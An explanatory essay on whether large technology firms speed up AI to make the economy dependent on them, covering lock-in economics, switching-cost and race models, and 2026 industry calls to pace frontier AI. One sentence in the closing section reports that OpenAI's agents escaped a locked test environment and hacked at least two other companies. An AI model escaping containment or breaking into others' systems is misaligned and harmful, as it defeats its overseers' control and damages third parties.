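# Whether large technology firms deliberately accelerate AI to make the wider economy dependent on them

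## What the claim says and what evidence would support it

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) get it through a few very large companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power that AI needs and build AI into products that people already use, while younger firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable systems. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

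Some critics think large technology firms push AI into businesses, governments and households as fast as they can so that all of them come to depend on it, and that this dependence will give a few companies lasting power. Others answer that competition forces the pace, or that dependence is just a result of selling something useful. Acceleration here means building or deploying AI faster than a firm would if it considered only current profit and known risks. Dependence means that the loss of a product or supplier would be costly and slow to repair.

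### Why a cloud owner wants more AI either way

The best-developed version of the charge comes from the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology firms. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* calls AI "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations make the important decisions and others cannot check them.

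One economic argument for the claim concerns cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Every chatbot answer uses some of that power, and somebody pays for it. If computing power stays scarce, cloud providers profit because they control the supply. If models become cheaper to run, providers can lower their prices, and customers may find so many new uses for AI that total demand for computing power still rises (economists call this the Jevons paradox). The AI Now Institute concludes that cloud firms are therefore "incentivized to boost AI demand either way".

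In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest that had needed far less computing power. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17% in a day, while Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The AI Now Institute takes this split as a sign that cheap models favour the companies that own the products, the distribution and the data centres. But one day of share prices is weak evidence, and neither Meta nor Apple makes most of its money by renting out computing power.

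The second step of the argument concerns money already spent. Data centres full of specialised AI chips are hard to convert to other uses. A firm that has built too many can accept the loss or use its market power, which is the ability to keep prices above cost, or offer worse terms than competition would allow, without losing most customers. The AI Now Institute expects such firms to "make demand happen, rather than accept huge write-offs". It also notes that firms can avoid some losses without doing this, because they lease some of their data centres. Microsoft walked away from several leases in early 2025. Spending has grown a good deal since then, and so has the potential loss.

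All this gives cloud providers a motive to raise demand, but it doesn't show that they want to make the economy dependent on them. A cinema chain with empty seats also has high fixed costs and every reason to sell more tickets, yet nobody depends on it. Changes in the cost of AI can't count for or against the argument either, because it implies the same conduct whether AI becomes cheaper or more expensive. One of its premises is also out of date. In 2025 the institute described a technology with "little market demand", but a year later the OECD reported faster adoption and more intensive use. If customers already want the technology, firms' haste to sell it needs less explanation.

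The critic's argument for dependence also relies on what customers do after they adopt AI. A company that hands its customer service to an AI system lets staff go, moves its records into the supplier's format and loses the knowledge of how it used to do the work. Going back then costs much more than never adopting AI would have. This makes demand last, which suits the owner of an expensive data centre. The supplier can follow an invest-then-harvest strategy, selling cheaply to win customers and raising prices once leaving is costly. If enough of the economy relies on the supplier, a government may feel obliged to provide a backstop, a stated or implied promise to cover a private firm's losses or debts, which is the fear behind talk of AI firms being "too big to fail". In its strongest form, the claim is that the firms foresee this sequence, want it, and accelerate AI to bring it about.

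### Five layers and unequal incentives

"Big Tech" is too broad a category for testing this claim, because the firms earn their money in different parts of the AI industry. Two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, divide the industry into five layers in *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025).

The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for the kind that AI mostly uses, and sells them together with its programming platform, CUDA, which has become the industry standard. The second layer is the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly three-quarters of the world market. The third is training data, which is less concentrated so far, though Gambacorta and Shreeti expect firms with their own stores of user data to benefit as fresh public data runs short. The fourth is models, the trained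 systems that developers can adapt to many tasks. The top layer is the applications that people use, such as ChatGPT, which had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024.

Competition varies a great deal between these layers. It looks lively in models, where the OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, and the firms offering the best quality for a given price typically kept that position for only a few months. The leading firms in chips and cloud change far less often.

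*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) places the 20 largest AI firms in these layers. Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta work in most or all of them, as do China's Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Chipmakers such as TSMC stick to their specialty. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders in models but sell little computing power to others. Both are AI developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind is another, but its parent, Alphabet, also owns a cloud business.

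A cloud provider earns money whenever a customer runs a model on its machines, no matter who made the model, while an AI developer earns money only when the customer picks one of its own. If a business on Amazon's cloud switches from Anthropic's Claude to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's permission, Anthropic loses a customer but Amazon doesn't. So a cloud provider can profit from an economy that depends on AI in general, whereas a developer needs customers to depend on its models in particular.

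Financial ties blur this contrast. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and in mid-2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia's incentives are different again, because it has a strong interest in wider AI use but good reason not to want three cloud companies to control it. It sells chips to anyone, but a few cloud giants buy most of them and now design their own. According to *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026), Nvidia therefore funds smaller cloud companies to broaden its customer base.

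### Speed, dependence, aim and power

The accusation joins four claims, and each could be true without the others.

- Speed: the firms build and deploy AI faster than current profit and known risks would justify.
- Dependence: customers, and in time whole sectors, reach a state in which losing AI or its supplier would be costly and slow to repair.
- Aim: the firms want that state and act to bring it about.
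- Power: the state lets them dictate prices or terms, or sway governments.

The economy might come to depend on AI without any rush by firms, as it did on electricity. A company might also try to make its customers dependent and fail because they keep leaving. Even where dependence exists, it need not bring power. Everyone depends on food, for example, but no single wheat farmer can dictate terms. The full accusation also requires that firms speed up AI in order to create dependence. A firm that would like to trap its customers, but hurries only because a competitor is three months behind, has not done what the critics allege.

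A business can depend on AI without depending on any one supplier. A law firm, for example, may be unable to work without AI but still able to switch between three suppliers from one week to the next. Using several competing suppliers at the same time is called multi-homing. Lock-in, by contrast, is dependence on one supplier that persists even when a rival offers a better deal. It results from switching costs, which include the money, time and retraining needed to change supplier and any data lost in the process.

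Free choice in one layer can also hide lock-in in another. Amazon runs a marketplace of models inside its cloud service, so a customer may try a dozen of them and remain tied to Amazon. Countries face a wider problem. The OECD notes that a country whose businesses import nearly all their AI is exposed to foreign export controls and selective access as well as high prices.

### Design, competitive pressure or by-product

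On the design reading, executives choose the pace, prices and terms of AI at least partly because these choices make leaving costly.

On the competitive-pressure reading, each firm would go more slowly if it could trust the others to do the same. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports both views from interviews with people who had signed that year's open letter asking developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, said that "this is all happening because of competition", though he also cited incentives toward power. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the companies were "aware of the power that they have now" and of the power still to come, but a firm can be aware of an effect it did not intend. Struckman and Kupiec received 37 replies to 143 emails, all from people already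 worried enough to sign, so the interviews help frame the dispute but cannot settle it.

On the by-product reading, dependence needs no plan, because customers build their work around a useful tool and later find that they cannot do without it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this view when he said that power had concentrated "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). The German translation company DeepL is a more concrete case. It had made its own European servers a selling point, then told customers in April 2026 that it would also use Amazon's. Kaltheuner and Saari, who both have ties to the AI Now Institute, think the many critics who saw a betrayal mistook "a structural pull" for a moral choice. In their account, DeepL's multinational clients wanted the same fast service everywhere, and no European provider could have supplied it. They do not clear Amazon of blame,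 since its hold on distribution and existing customers is part of the pull. But a pull this strong would draw companies in whether or not anyone at Amazon had planned it.

If the design reading is right, the record should look different from what the other two would lead one to expect:

| Evidence | Design | Competitive pressure | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Decision-makers name the cost of leaving as a goal and set launches or prices to raise it | Plans dwell on rivals' releases and the fear of falling behind | Plans dwell on usefulness, sales and costs |
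| Prices | Below cost now, with planned rises once customers cannot leave | Below cost for as long as rivals also cut | Close to cost, apart from short trials |
| Contracts | Exit fees, exclusivity or bundling that pay off only by holding customers | Terms match rivals' and loosen when customers bargain | Ordinary terms, with easy export of data |
| Switching | Rare, because suppliers have put up barriers | Common, because rivals pay customers to move | Rare where customers have rebuilt their own work around the tool |
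| A slowdown | Firms resist even one that binds every rival | Firms refuse to slow alone but accept a binding limit on all | Firms resist in proportion to the sales they would lose |

(Bundling means selling an AI product, or switching it on, together with another product that the customer already uses.)

Some rows distinguish between explanations better than others. Low prices fit both design and competition, and only an expectation of raising them later distinguishes the two. Rare switching fits both design and by-product, so it matters who made switching difficult. For example, large cloud providers charge more for moving data out than the transfer costs them, and more than smaller rivals charge, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti's *Big techs' AI empire*, which draws on work from 2024. The providers created this barrier themselves, but the fees are older than the AI boom, and they show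 a wish to keep cloud customers without showing that anyone hurried AI for that purpose. The slowdown row also has a weakness, since a firm that is ahead might welcome a pause that preserves its lead.

The readings can also be true together. Frost and colleagues cite research on innovative industries in which firms first compete fiercely to win the market, then many leave and the market becomes concentrated among the survivors. In such a contest, a firm hurries because of its rivals and also because it expects to keep the customers it wins. Separating these motives requires asking whether the firm would have moved as fast if every customer could leave without expense or difficulty. If it would have, the design reading explains none of its speed.

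### Intent, and the ordinary wish to keep customers

Motive is harder to establish for a company than for a person, because a company has no single mind. A sales manager might want an exit fee, while an engineer might choose a proprietary file format because it is quicker to build. The chief executive might assure investors that customers will stay for years and assure a regulator that they can leave tomorrow, wanting something from each audience. Legal training teaches staff not to write "lock-in" in an email, so the absence of incriminating documents proves little, and one boastful memo from a junior employee proves only slightly more.

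A firm can reasonably be said to aim at dependence when the people with authority to decide choose a measure because it makes leaving harder for customers, and would not have chosen it otherwise. The strongest evidence is a decision that costs the firm money now and can pay off only if customers are unable to leave, preferably with a record of the decision-makers' reasons. Showing that a firm benefits from dependence is not enough, because firms can benefit from things they did not set out to cause.

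Even good evidence of this kind may show only ordinary business practice. Every business wants its customers to stay, and most set targets for renewals, reward loyalty and try to make their products part of a daily routine. It is a much larger ambition to want an economy in which businesses, public agencies and households have to accept AI on whatever terms the suppliers set, because going without it would cripple them. Evidence for that ambition would have to concern more than a firm's own customers. It might be a plan that counts a government's inability to do without AI as an asset, a campaign against keeping non-AI fallbacks in hospitals or tax offices, or heavy spending to spread AI in places where rivals would make many of the sales.

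Few firms would willingly spend money to make the economy dependent on AI in general, since the spender bears the whole cost and shares the gain with its competitors. A cloud provider with a large market share recovers more of that gain than a developer whose customers can quickly switch models. On incentives alone, this aim is therefore more plausible for Amazon, Microsoft or Google than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which gain little from an economy dependent on AI if it runs on another company's model.

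## When it pays to make customers dependent: the economic theory

A supplier can profit from customers who find it hard to leave, but its rivals know this too and will pay to win those customers first. Whether lock-in is profitable depends on the outcome of that competition. Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s, using examples such as banks, software and airlines. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, describes how each firm must choose between keeping its price low to win market share and raising it to profit from the customers it already has. A firm with an invest-then-harvest strategy keeps its price low at first and raises it later.

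### A two-period example

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2001) gives the simplest version of the theory. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

Suppose an AI service costs 10 per period to supply, and changing supplier costs the customer 8. In the second period, a rival offers the service at cost, for 10. Switching would cost the customer 18 in total, so the current supplier can charge just under 18 and keep the customer.

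A customer that has signed up is thus worth 8 in later profit. Both firms know this in the first period, so each will accept a loss of up to 8 to win the customer. If they compete fully, the first price falls to 2. The customer pays 2 and then 18, or 20 in total, the same as it would have paid if changing supplier cost nothing. The supplier loses 8 and then earns 8, so it makes no money from locking the customer in, even though it did so deliberately.

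If only a few firms can afford such losses and they stop cutting prices at 6, the supplier loses 4 per customer at first, earns 8 later and keeps 4. If 30% of its customers can leave freely, perhaps because they already use two suppliers, it earns 8 on only the other 70%, or 5.6 per original customer. After the early loss of 4, it keeps 1.6. If half the customers can leave freely, its profit falls to zero.

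If the rivals have shut down by the second period, nobody offers the service for 10. The supplier can then charge as much as the service is worth to a customer whose only alternative is to do without AI, which in this example could be 40.

| Situation | First price | Second price | Supplier's profit per customer | Total paid by a customer who stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing supplier costs nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
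| Switching cost of 8, full early competition | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Few firms can fund losses | 6 | 18 | 4 | 24 |
| The same, but 30% of customers leave freely | 6 | 18 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Few firms can fund losses, and rivals are gone by the second period | 6 | 40 | 26 | 46 |

Being locked in to one supplier affects prices differently from depending on AI in general. While a rival is still selling at cost, the second price is 18 whether the service is worth 25 to the customer or 2,500, because only the cost of changing supplier lets the current supplier charge more than its rival. If that cost is zero, even a customer that cannot work without AI pays 10. An economy's dependence on AI therefore gives AI suppliers power over prices only if competition between them has already failed.

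### What could stop rivals from bidding the profit away

The strategy is profitable only if something keeps the early price from falling all the way to 2. One obstacle to such a low price is the need to finance the early losses. A firm that signs up a million customers at that price must find 8 million before the later profits arrive. A company with a profitable older business can pay this out of its own earnings, while a start-up has to find investors who believe those profits will come.

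Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives a less obvious reason. A firm that loses the first round usually expects some later profit, because it can win over the rival's least attached customers. If losing is worth 3, no firm will cut its early price so far that winning is worth less than 3, so the early price stops falling at 5. Buyers also respond less to an early discount when they suspect that a higher price will follow. For such reasons, most theoretical models imply that switching costs raise profits, though Klemperer found little convincing evidence of this from real markets and only a few laboratory experiments that supported it.

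A supplier can also benefit from buyers who wrongly expect to switch later. Short-sightedness alone doesn't help it, because a buyer who looks only at the first price will still take the lowest one, and the two firms will still bid it down to 2. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2021), in *Procrastination Markets*, model people who give too much weight to effort they must make today and believe they will behave differently tomorrow. If such a buyer counts future savings at 80% of their value, a switching cost of 8 can sustain a price gap of 10, since a saving of 10 then feels like only 8.

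Worse, buyers have little reason to compare opening offers carefully when they expect a better one soon. Suppose two firms each offer a sign-up bonus. Someone who plans to collect both and end up with the cheaper service will take the more expensive one first, and then never get round to leaving. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that such bonuses return very little of the later profit to customers. They also find that more competitors can make matters worse, because frequent offers make it easier to put off a decision.

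They had credit cards and household energy in mind. A company with a purchasing department and a scheduled renewal date would probably procrastinate less than a household about switching suppliers. But new AI models appear so often that waiting for the next one can always seem sensible, and a firm that waits keeps paying its current supplier.

The remaining possibility is that rivals go out of business before the firm starts to profit from its locked-in customers. Older theory supports the critics less here than they might expect. *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), which later writers cite for the invest-then-harvest pattern, models two firms in a market where new buyers keep arriving alongside established ones. In the model, the firm with attached customers usually concentrates on them and leaves the new buyers to its rival, so lock-in encourages entry.

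The reason is easiest to see when a firm must charge everyone the same price. A supplier with 100 captive customers at 18 could cut its price to 12 to attract 10 new ones. It would give up 600 from its captive customers to earn 20 from the new ones. A newcomer with no captive customers has nothing to give up, so it takes the new buyers, and the big firm slowly shrinks. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect.

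Farrell and Shapiro found that entry kept recurring even with economies of scale (average cost falling as output grows). But Farrell and Klemperer point out that this model has in effect one new and one old buyer in each period, so it is unsurprising that the firms take turns. If large firms have much lower costs, the leader can instead undercut its smaller rivals, drive them out and keep the market. Which outcome better describes AI depends largely on how much lower large firms' costs are.

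### Scale, tipping and control of the supply chain

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large one-off expense. By one estimate, the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller one-off expense. Answering each request costs little by comparison, so the average cost falls as customers are added. The same model can also be put to many uses, such as editing text, planning holidays and checking computer code.

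The two-period example counted only the cost of serving customers. If training costs another 800, a supplier that nets 4 per customer fails with 100 customers, because it earns only 400, but makes a profit with 400 customers, because it earns 1,600. Firms that keep selling at the cost of serving a customer never recover their training costs, so a price war at that level has to end, either with higher prices or with fewer firms. A later price rise is therefore not proof of exploitation, because a supplier with 100 customers would have to net 8 from each just to cover the training bill.

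Korinek and Vipra see a precedent in the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered in the hope of monopoly profits, competed hard and lost money for years, until a few survivors began to earn those profits. Economists say that a market "tips" when a small lead reinforces itself until one firm has nearly the whole market. Economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and users' inertia helped to tip the platform markets.

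These forces apply unevenly to AI. Scale matters more than it did for platforms, since spending on computing power for the largest training runs had grown about threefold a year. As that spending rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, but the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra leave open which will grow faster. Network effects are weaker, because a chatbot gets little better for one user when another joins. User data helps improve models but isn't the main source of quality, and a developer that is behind can catch up if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before. Inertia protects the leading developer much as it protected leading platforms.

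AI adds a fifth force that platforms lacked. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, and may pull further ahead each time. This could produce a lasting monopoly unless progress becomes harder at the same rate.

Competition has so far been stronger than the tipping theory suggests. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market with one clear leader, but they had to revise it because sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. The OECD later counted 47 developers of language models. The market could still consolidate, as platform markets did after years of fierce competition. Open-weight models are a better reason to doubt that it will, because a downloaded model remains usable even if a predatory competitor drives its developer out of business, although somebody needs the computing power to run it.

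A firm can also gain an advantage without outlasting its rivals, by combining with a company above or below it in the supply chain (vertical integration). An AI developer can combine upstream with an owner of chips, cloud computing or data, or downstream with a seller of office software or another product that already has users. The danger is foreclosure, in which the combined firm denies rivals an input or a route to customers. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models, could use that position against OpenAI. They also list benefits of integration, including that a combined firm adds only one profit margin to the final price where two separate firms may each add their own, and that close coordination can improve quality.

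Dependent customers may also face higher prices in a different layer from the one where they see competition. For example, model developers could keep selling at 10 indefinitely while a cloud owner charges 18.

### What one adopter leaves out of account

The discussion so far has covered only how well each customer protects its own interests, but one firm's adoption of AI also affects how easily others could do without it.

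Suppose 100 firms can each save 5 by replacing their translators with AI. Each adoption leads some translators to retire or retrain, which leaves every other firm 0.1 worse off. Firms that still employ translators have to pay more for them. Firms that already use AI would find it harder to go back, and we assume the supplier charges them 0.1 more as a result. Each adopter therefore saves 5 but costs the other 99 firms 9.9 in total. Adopting is still the best choice for each firm, because it has no reason to count the loss to others and would be harmed by their adoptions even if it kept its translators. So all 100 adopt, even if they foresee the result, and each ends up 4.9 worse off than if none had.

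Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a whole economy in which firms that adopt AI ignore its effect on other people's wages and the fact that their payments for AI leave the country.

In the model, a country imports AI from a single foreign company, which sets the price. The "foreign" company can also represent a domestic one whose profits reach few people. The country has two sectors, and neither exports. The first, which could be care or teaching, employs skilled and unskilled workers, and each additional worker adds less output than the last. The second contains many firms with slightly different products. Each firm either uses no AI or adopts it fully, in which case it no longer needs any unskilled workers.

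The supplier can charge a usage fee or an access fee. A usage fee, paid on each unit of output, raises the adopting firm's running costs, and the firm passes the increase on in its prices. An access fee, a fixed sum each firm pays to use AI, doesn't change the cost of producing another unit but makes it harder to break even, so fewer firms survive and consumers have less choice. If the access fee equals the firm's other fixed cost and national income stays the same, the number of firms halves.

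How much can the supplier charge? A firm will pay only if it does at least as well with AI as it would without it, given that its competitors have adopted. The fees that just satisfy this condition form what Athey and Scott Morton call the adoption frontier:

*highest usage fee = C × (F / (F + A))^(1/(σ − 1)) − W*

C is the unit cost of a firm without AI, F is the firm's other fixed cost, A is the access fee, and W is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm using AI still needs for each unit. σ measures how readily consumers swap one product for another. If C is 100, W is 40 and σ is 3, the usage fee can go up to 60 when there is no access fee. An access fee equal to F lowers that limit to about 31, if wages stay the same.

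The supplier typically uses both fees to charge as much as the frontier allows. Firms that adopt AI are then barely better off than if they had refused, and most of the gain goes abroad. The frontier also explains why capping one fee may achieve little. If a regulator bans the access fee in the example, the supplier can raise its usage fee from 31 towards 60. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would have to restrain both fees.

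Displaced workers can suffer "double harm". When AI is cheap, firms in the second sector let their unskilled workers go, and these workers crowd into the first sector, where their wages fall. If the supplier then raises its fees modestly, prices rise and choice shrinks, so those wages buy less. The increase brings no jobs back because firms in this model either use AI or don't, whereas in a standard model more expensive technology would help displaced workers by leading firms to hire people again. Higher fees may still leave unskilled workers somewhat better off if the first sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

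The model is incomplete as an argument about dependence because it has no switching costs, no second period and no rival supplier. The harm therefore comes from a monopoly that Athey and Scott Morton assume from the start. One of the model's mechanisms also works against dependence. When every other firm has adopted AI, a single firm that returned to the old way of working could hire the displaced workers for less. The supplier has to keep its fees low enough to prevent this.

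Athey and Scott Morton discuss the opposite effect outside their formal model. If adoption destroys skills and organisations that are expensive to rebuild, a country has fewer alternatives and bargains from a weaker position. Both effects could occur at different times. In the year after the layoffs, many translators are looking for work, but twenty years later there may be hardly any. The critics' case depends on the later period, for which there is so far a plausible argument but no worked-out model. The paper appears in the conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which also includes a comment by Catherine Tucker (2025).

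### Harvesting through quality

A customer who fears a price rise could ask for a long contract. Farrell and Klemperer note that, in theory, switching costs give firms no market power if the firms can commit to future prices and quality. But quality is much harder to write into a contract than price. A supplier could keep its fee at 10 and let the service deteriorate, for instance by answering more slowly or by putting a cheaper model behind the same name.

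In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model one form of this, in which the supplier neglects to prevent harm. The supplier first decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much effort to put into making it safe. The customer then decides how closely to watch it. If something goes wrong and there is evidence of it, the regulator can penalise the supplier and the customer can recover part of its loss.

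In Burnat and Davidson's model, lock-in weakens the customer's bargaining power. The model takes the share of a loss that the customer could otherwise recover and divides it by one plus the switching cost. A switching cost of 1 halves the share, and a switching cost of 9 cuts it to a tenth of its original value, because the supplier has little reason to act on a complaint when it knows that the customer will stay. The customer then has less reason to look for faults, so the supplier is less likely to be caught and spends less on safety.

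In the worked example, a system on which the supplier spends nothing has a 60% probability of causing harm. The supplier does enough to reduce this to 37% when the switching cost is 9, and to 27% when it is 1. In both cases the supplier provides exactly the documentation the rules require, so the paperwork looks the same. Strong independent audits eliminate the harm in the example, even if the customer remains locked in. Lock-in makes weak outside checks more damaging, but harm can occur without it.

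The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The model has a single supplier, leaves out prices and treats the switching cost as given. It explains what a supplier might do with customers who cannot leave, but not how they got into that position.

### Why the models cannot settle motive

All these models assume that firms pursue profit and foresee how their customers will react. The assumption is there to give definite answers, so the models are not evidence that real executives think this way. The models also do not include a firm's choice of how fast to develop AI, so any link with acceleration is an extension of the theory.

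The theory extends naturally to the timing of entry, though. If changing supplier costs nothing, a firm that arrives a year late can still win every customer by offering a better product. If it costs 8, a latecomer has to make up that difference, so it is worth paying to arrive first. In the version with full early competition, every firm plans to raise prices once its customers are dependent, but each sells at a loss early on because the others do, and none makes a profit overall. The internal plans of such a firm would contain evidence of both deliberate design and competitive pressure, and both explanations would be correct.

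Prices cannot exclude the by-product reading either, since the second price is 18 regardless of who created the switching cost of 8.

The models are more useful for explaining when a firm would deliberately make leaving harder. Suppose it can raise the switching cost from 8 to 9. If firms compete fully for new customers, it gains nothing from them, because the first price falls from 2 to 1. It gains 1 from each existing customer. A firm that spends money on such a barrier must therefore either expect weak competition for new customers or aim to earn more from existing ones. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers could not sell blades to fit them. Klemperer and Farrell (2006), in a later version of *Coordination and Lock-In*, judge that incompatible products are often more profitable than compatible ones, especially for dominant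 firms that already have many customers.

Even a firm with no hope of a net gain would offer a low launch price. If a supplier adds a barrier to switching after customers have adopted its product, that is therefore much stronger evidence than a low price that it meant to make them dependent.

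## Competition as the rival explanation, and the firms' calls to slow down

A firm may also hurry because its leaders fear falling behind a rival. Microsoft's executives worried about falling behind Google as early as 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released and before either company had chatbot customers to keep. Such fear can push both firms to a pace that neither wants, as a simple game-theory model can show.

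### A race that neither firm wants

Suppose two AI developers each choose between going slow, which leaves time for testing, and going fast. If both go slow, each earns 6. If both go fast, each earns 4, because they spend more and have more accidents. If only one goes fast, it wins most of the customers and earns 8, while the other earns 1.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm goes slow | Firm 6, rival 6 | Firm 1, rival 8 |
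| Firm goes fast | Firm 8, rival 1 | Firm 4, rival 4 |

Each firm earns more by going fast, whatever the other does. It earns 8 instead of 6 against a slow rival, and 4 instead of 1 against a fast one. So both go fast and earn 4, although each would earn 6 if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July. A promise to slow down would not help, because each firm gains 2 by breaking it if the other keeps it. A fine of 4 for going fast would make going slow the better choice, and both firms would support it because each would then earn 6 instead of 4.

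The same pattern appears in economists' models of patent races, in which only the first firm to make an invention profits from it. Glenn Loury showed in 1979 that the firms in such a race together spend more on research than is best for society, because each ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that firms try hardest when they are close together in the race. Competing AI models are close in this way, with a lead usually lasting only a few months.

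In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled AI development as a race between teams. In their model, a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, but a disaster is more likely if the winner has been less careful. The danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It can also increase when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners.

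US law makes an agreement to pause hard to reach. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a joint pause would be illegal regardless of its benefits if a court considered it a restriction of output. The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models. The more firmly firms commit to such a scheme, the more it may look like a cartel. Competitors that want to slow down therefore have a good reason to ask for a law.

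### What captive customers would change

A firm that goes fast may also gain customers who will later find it hard to leave. If those customers add 5 to its profit, each firm earns 9 when both go fast and still earns 6 when both go slow, so neither wants an agreement any more. Firms' attitudes to a binding slowdown can therefore help to separate the design reading from the competitive-pressure reading.

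The test can fail to identify a firm that wants lock-in, because such a firm may still sign the agreement. If captive customers are worth only 1, two fast firms earn 5 each and still prefer the agreement. In this game, a firm refuses only when captive customers are worth more than 2. Competition for new customers can also eliminate that value. If firms with an invest-then-harvest strategy give away all their later profit in early discounts, the extra 5 disappears, and even firms that lock in their customers on purpose would welcome a rule that slowed everyone down.

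Refusing the agreement also does not prove that a firm wants captive customers. Suppose the agreement does not bind a developer in another country, which would take 3 from each firm that slows down. The two firms then earn 3 each under the agreement and 4 each without it, so they would refuse even if neither stood to gain captive customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, limits his own proposal for a similar reason. He thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because after that the unrestrained projects would pull ahead.

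### The calls of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, Axios reported. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

A week later, employees of the AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" ("frontier" is the industry's word for its most advanced systems). On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research, and asked the US government to support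 an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*).

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the tools were for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed that need "at some point in the future". Nobody who signed had to slow anything down, and a firm that valued captive customers highly could have supported the letter without giving anything up.

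By early September the language was stronger. Pachocki, who is in charge of research at one of the firms, wrote that no developer had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. The first part of the critics' claim is that firms build AI faster than known risks justify, and Pachocki's remark comes close to admitting that they soon would.

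Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with an essay on September 12. He argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) had sped up progress since the summer, and that developers had to slow it down. Three rivals backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". His support was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but wanted to work through the details.

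Two more detailed proposals came on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their models and admit outside evaluators to their offices. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes the powers the government would gain. It could block a model's release or stop a training run. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

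On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal sets no first limit, names no one to check compliance and includes no penalty. In the two-firm game, both firms still go fast if their agreement carries no fine. Each developer would also learn from published perplexity scores how close its rivals are, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model that knowledge can be dangerous when no binding limit exists.

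| Call | What it obliges the firm to do now | Rules it proposes for everyone | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | None yet, only work on tools for slowing down | All development and sales |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic gives outside evaluators employee-like access | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Further training, and sales of existing models |
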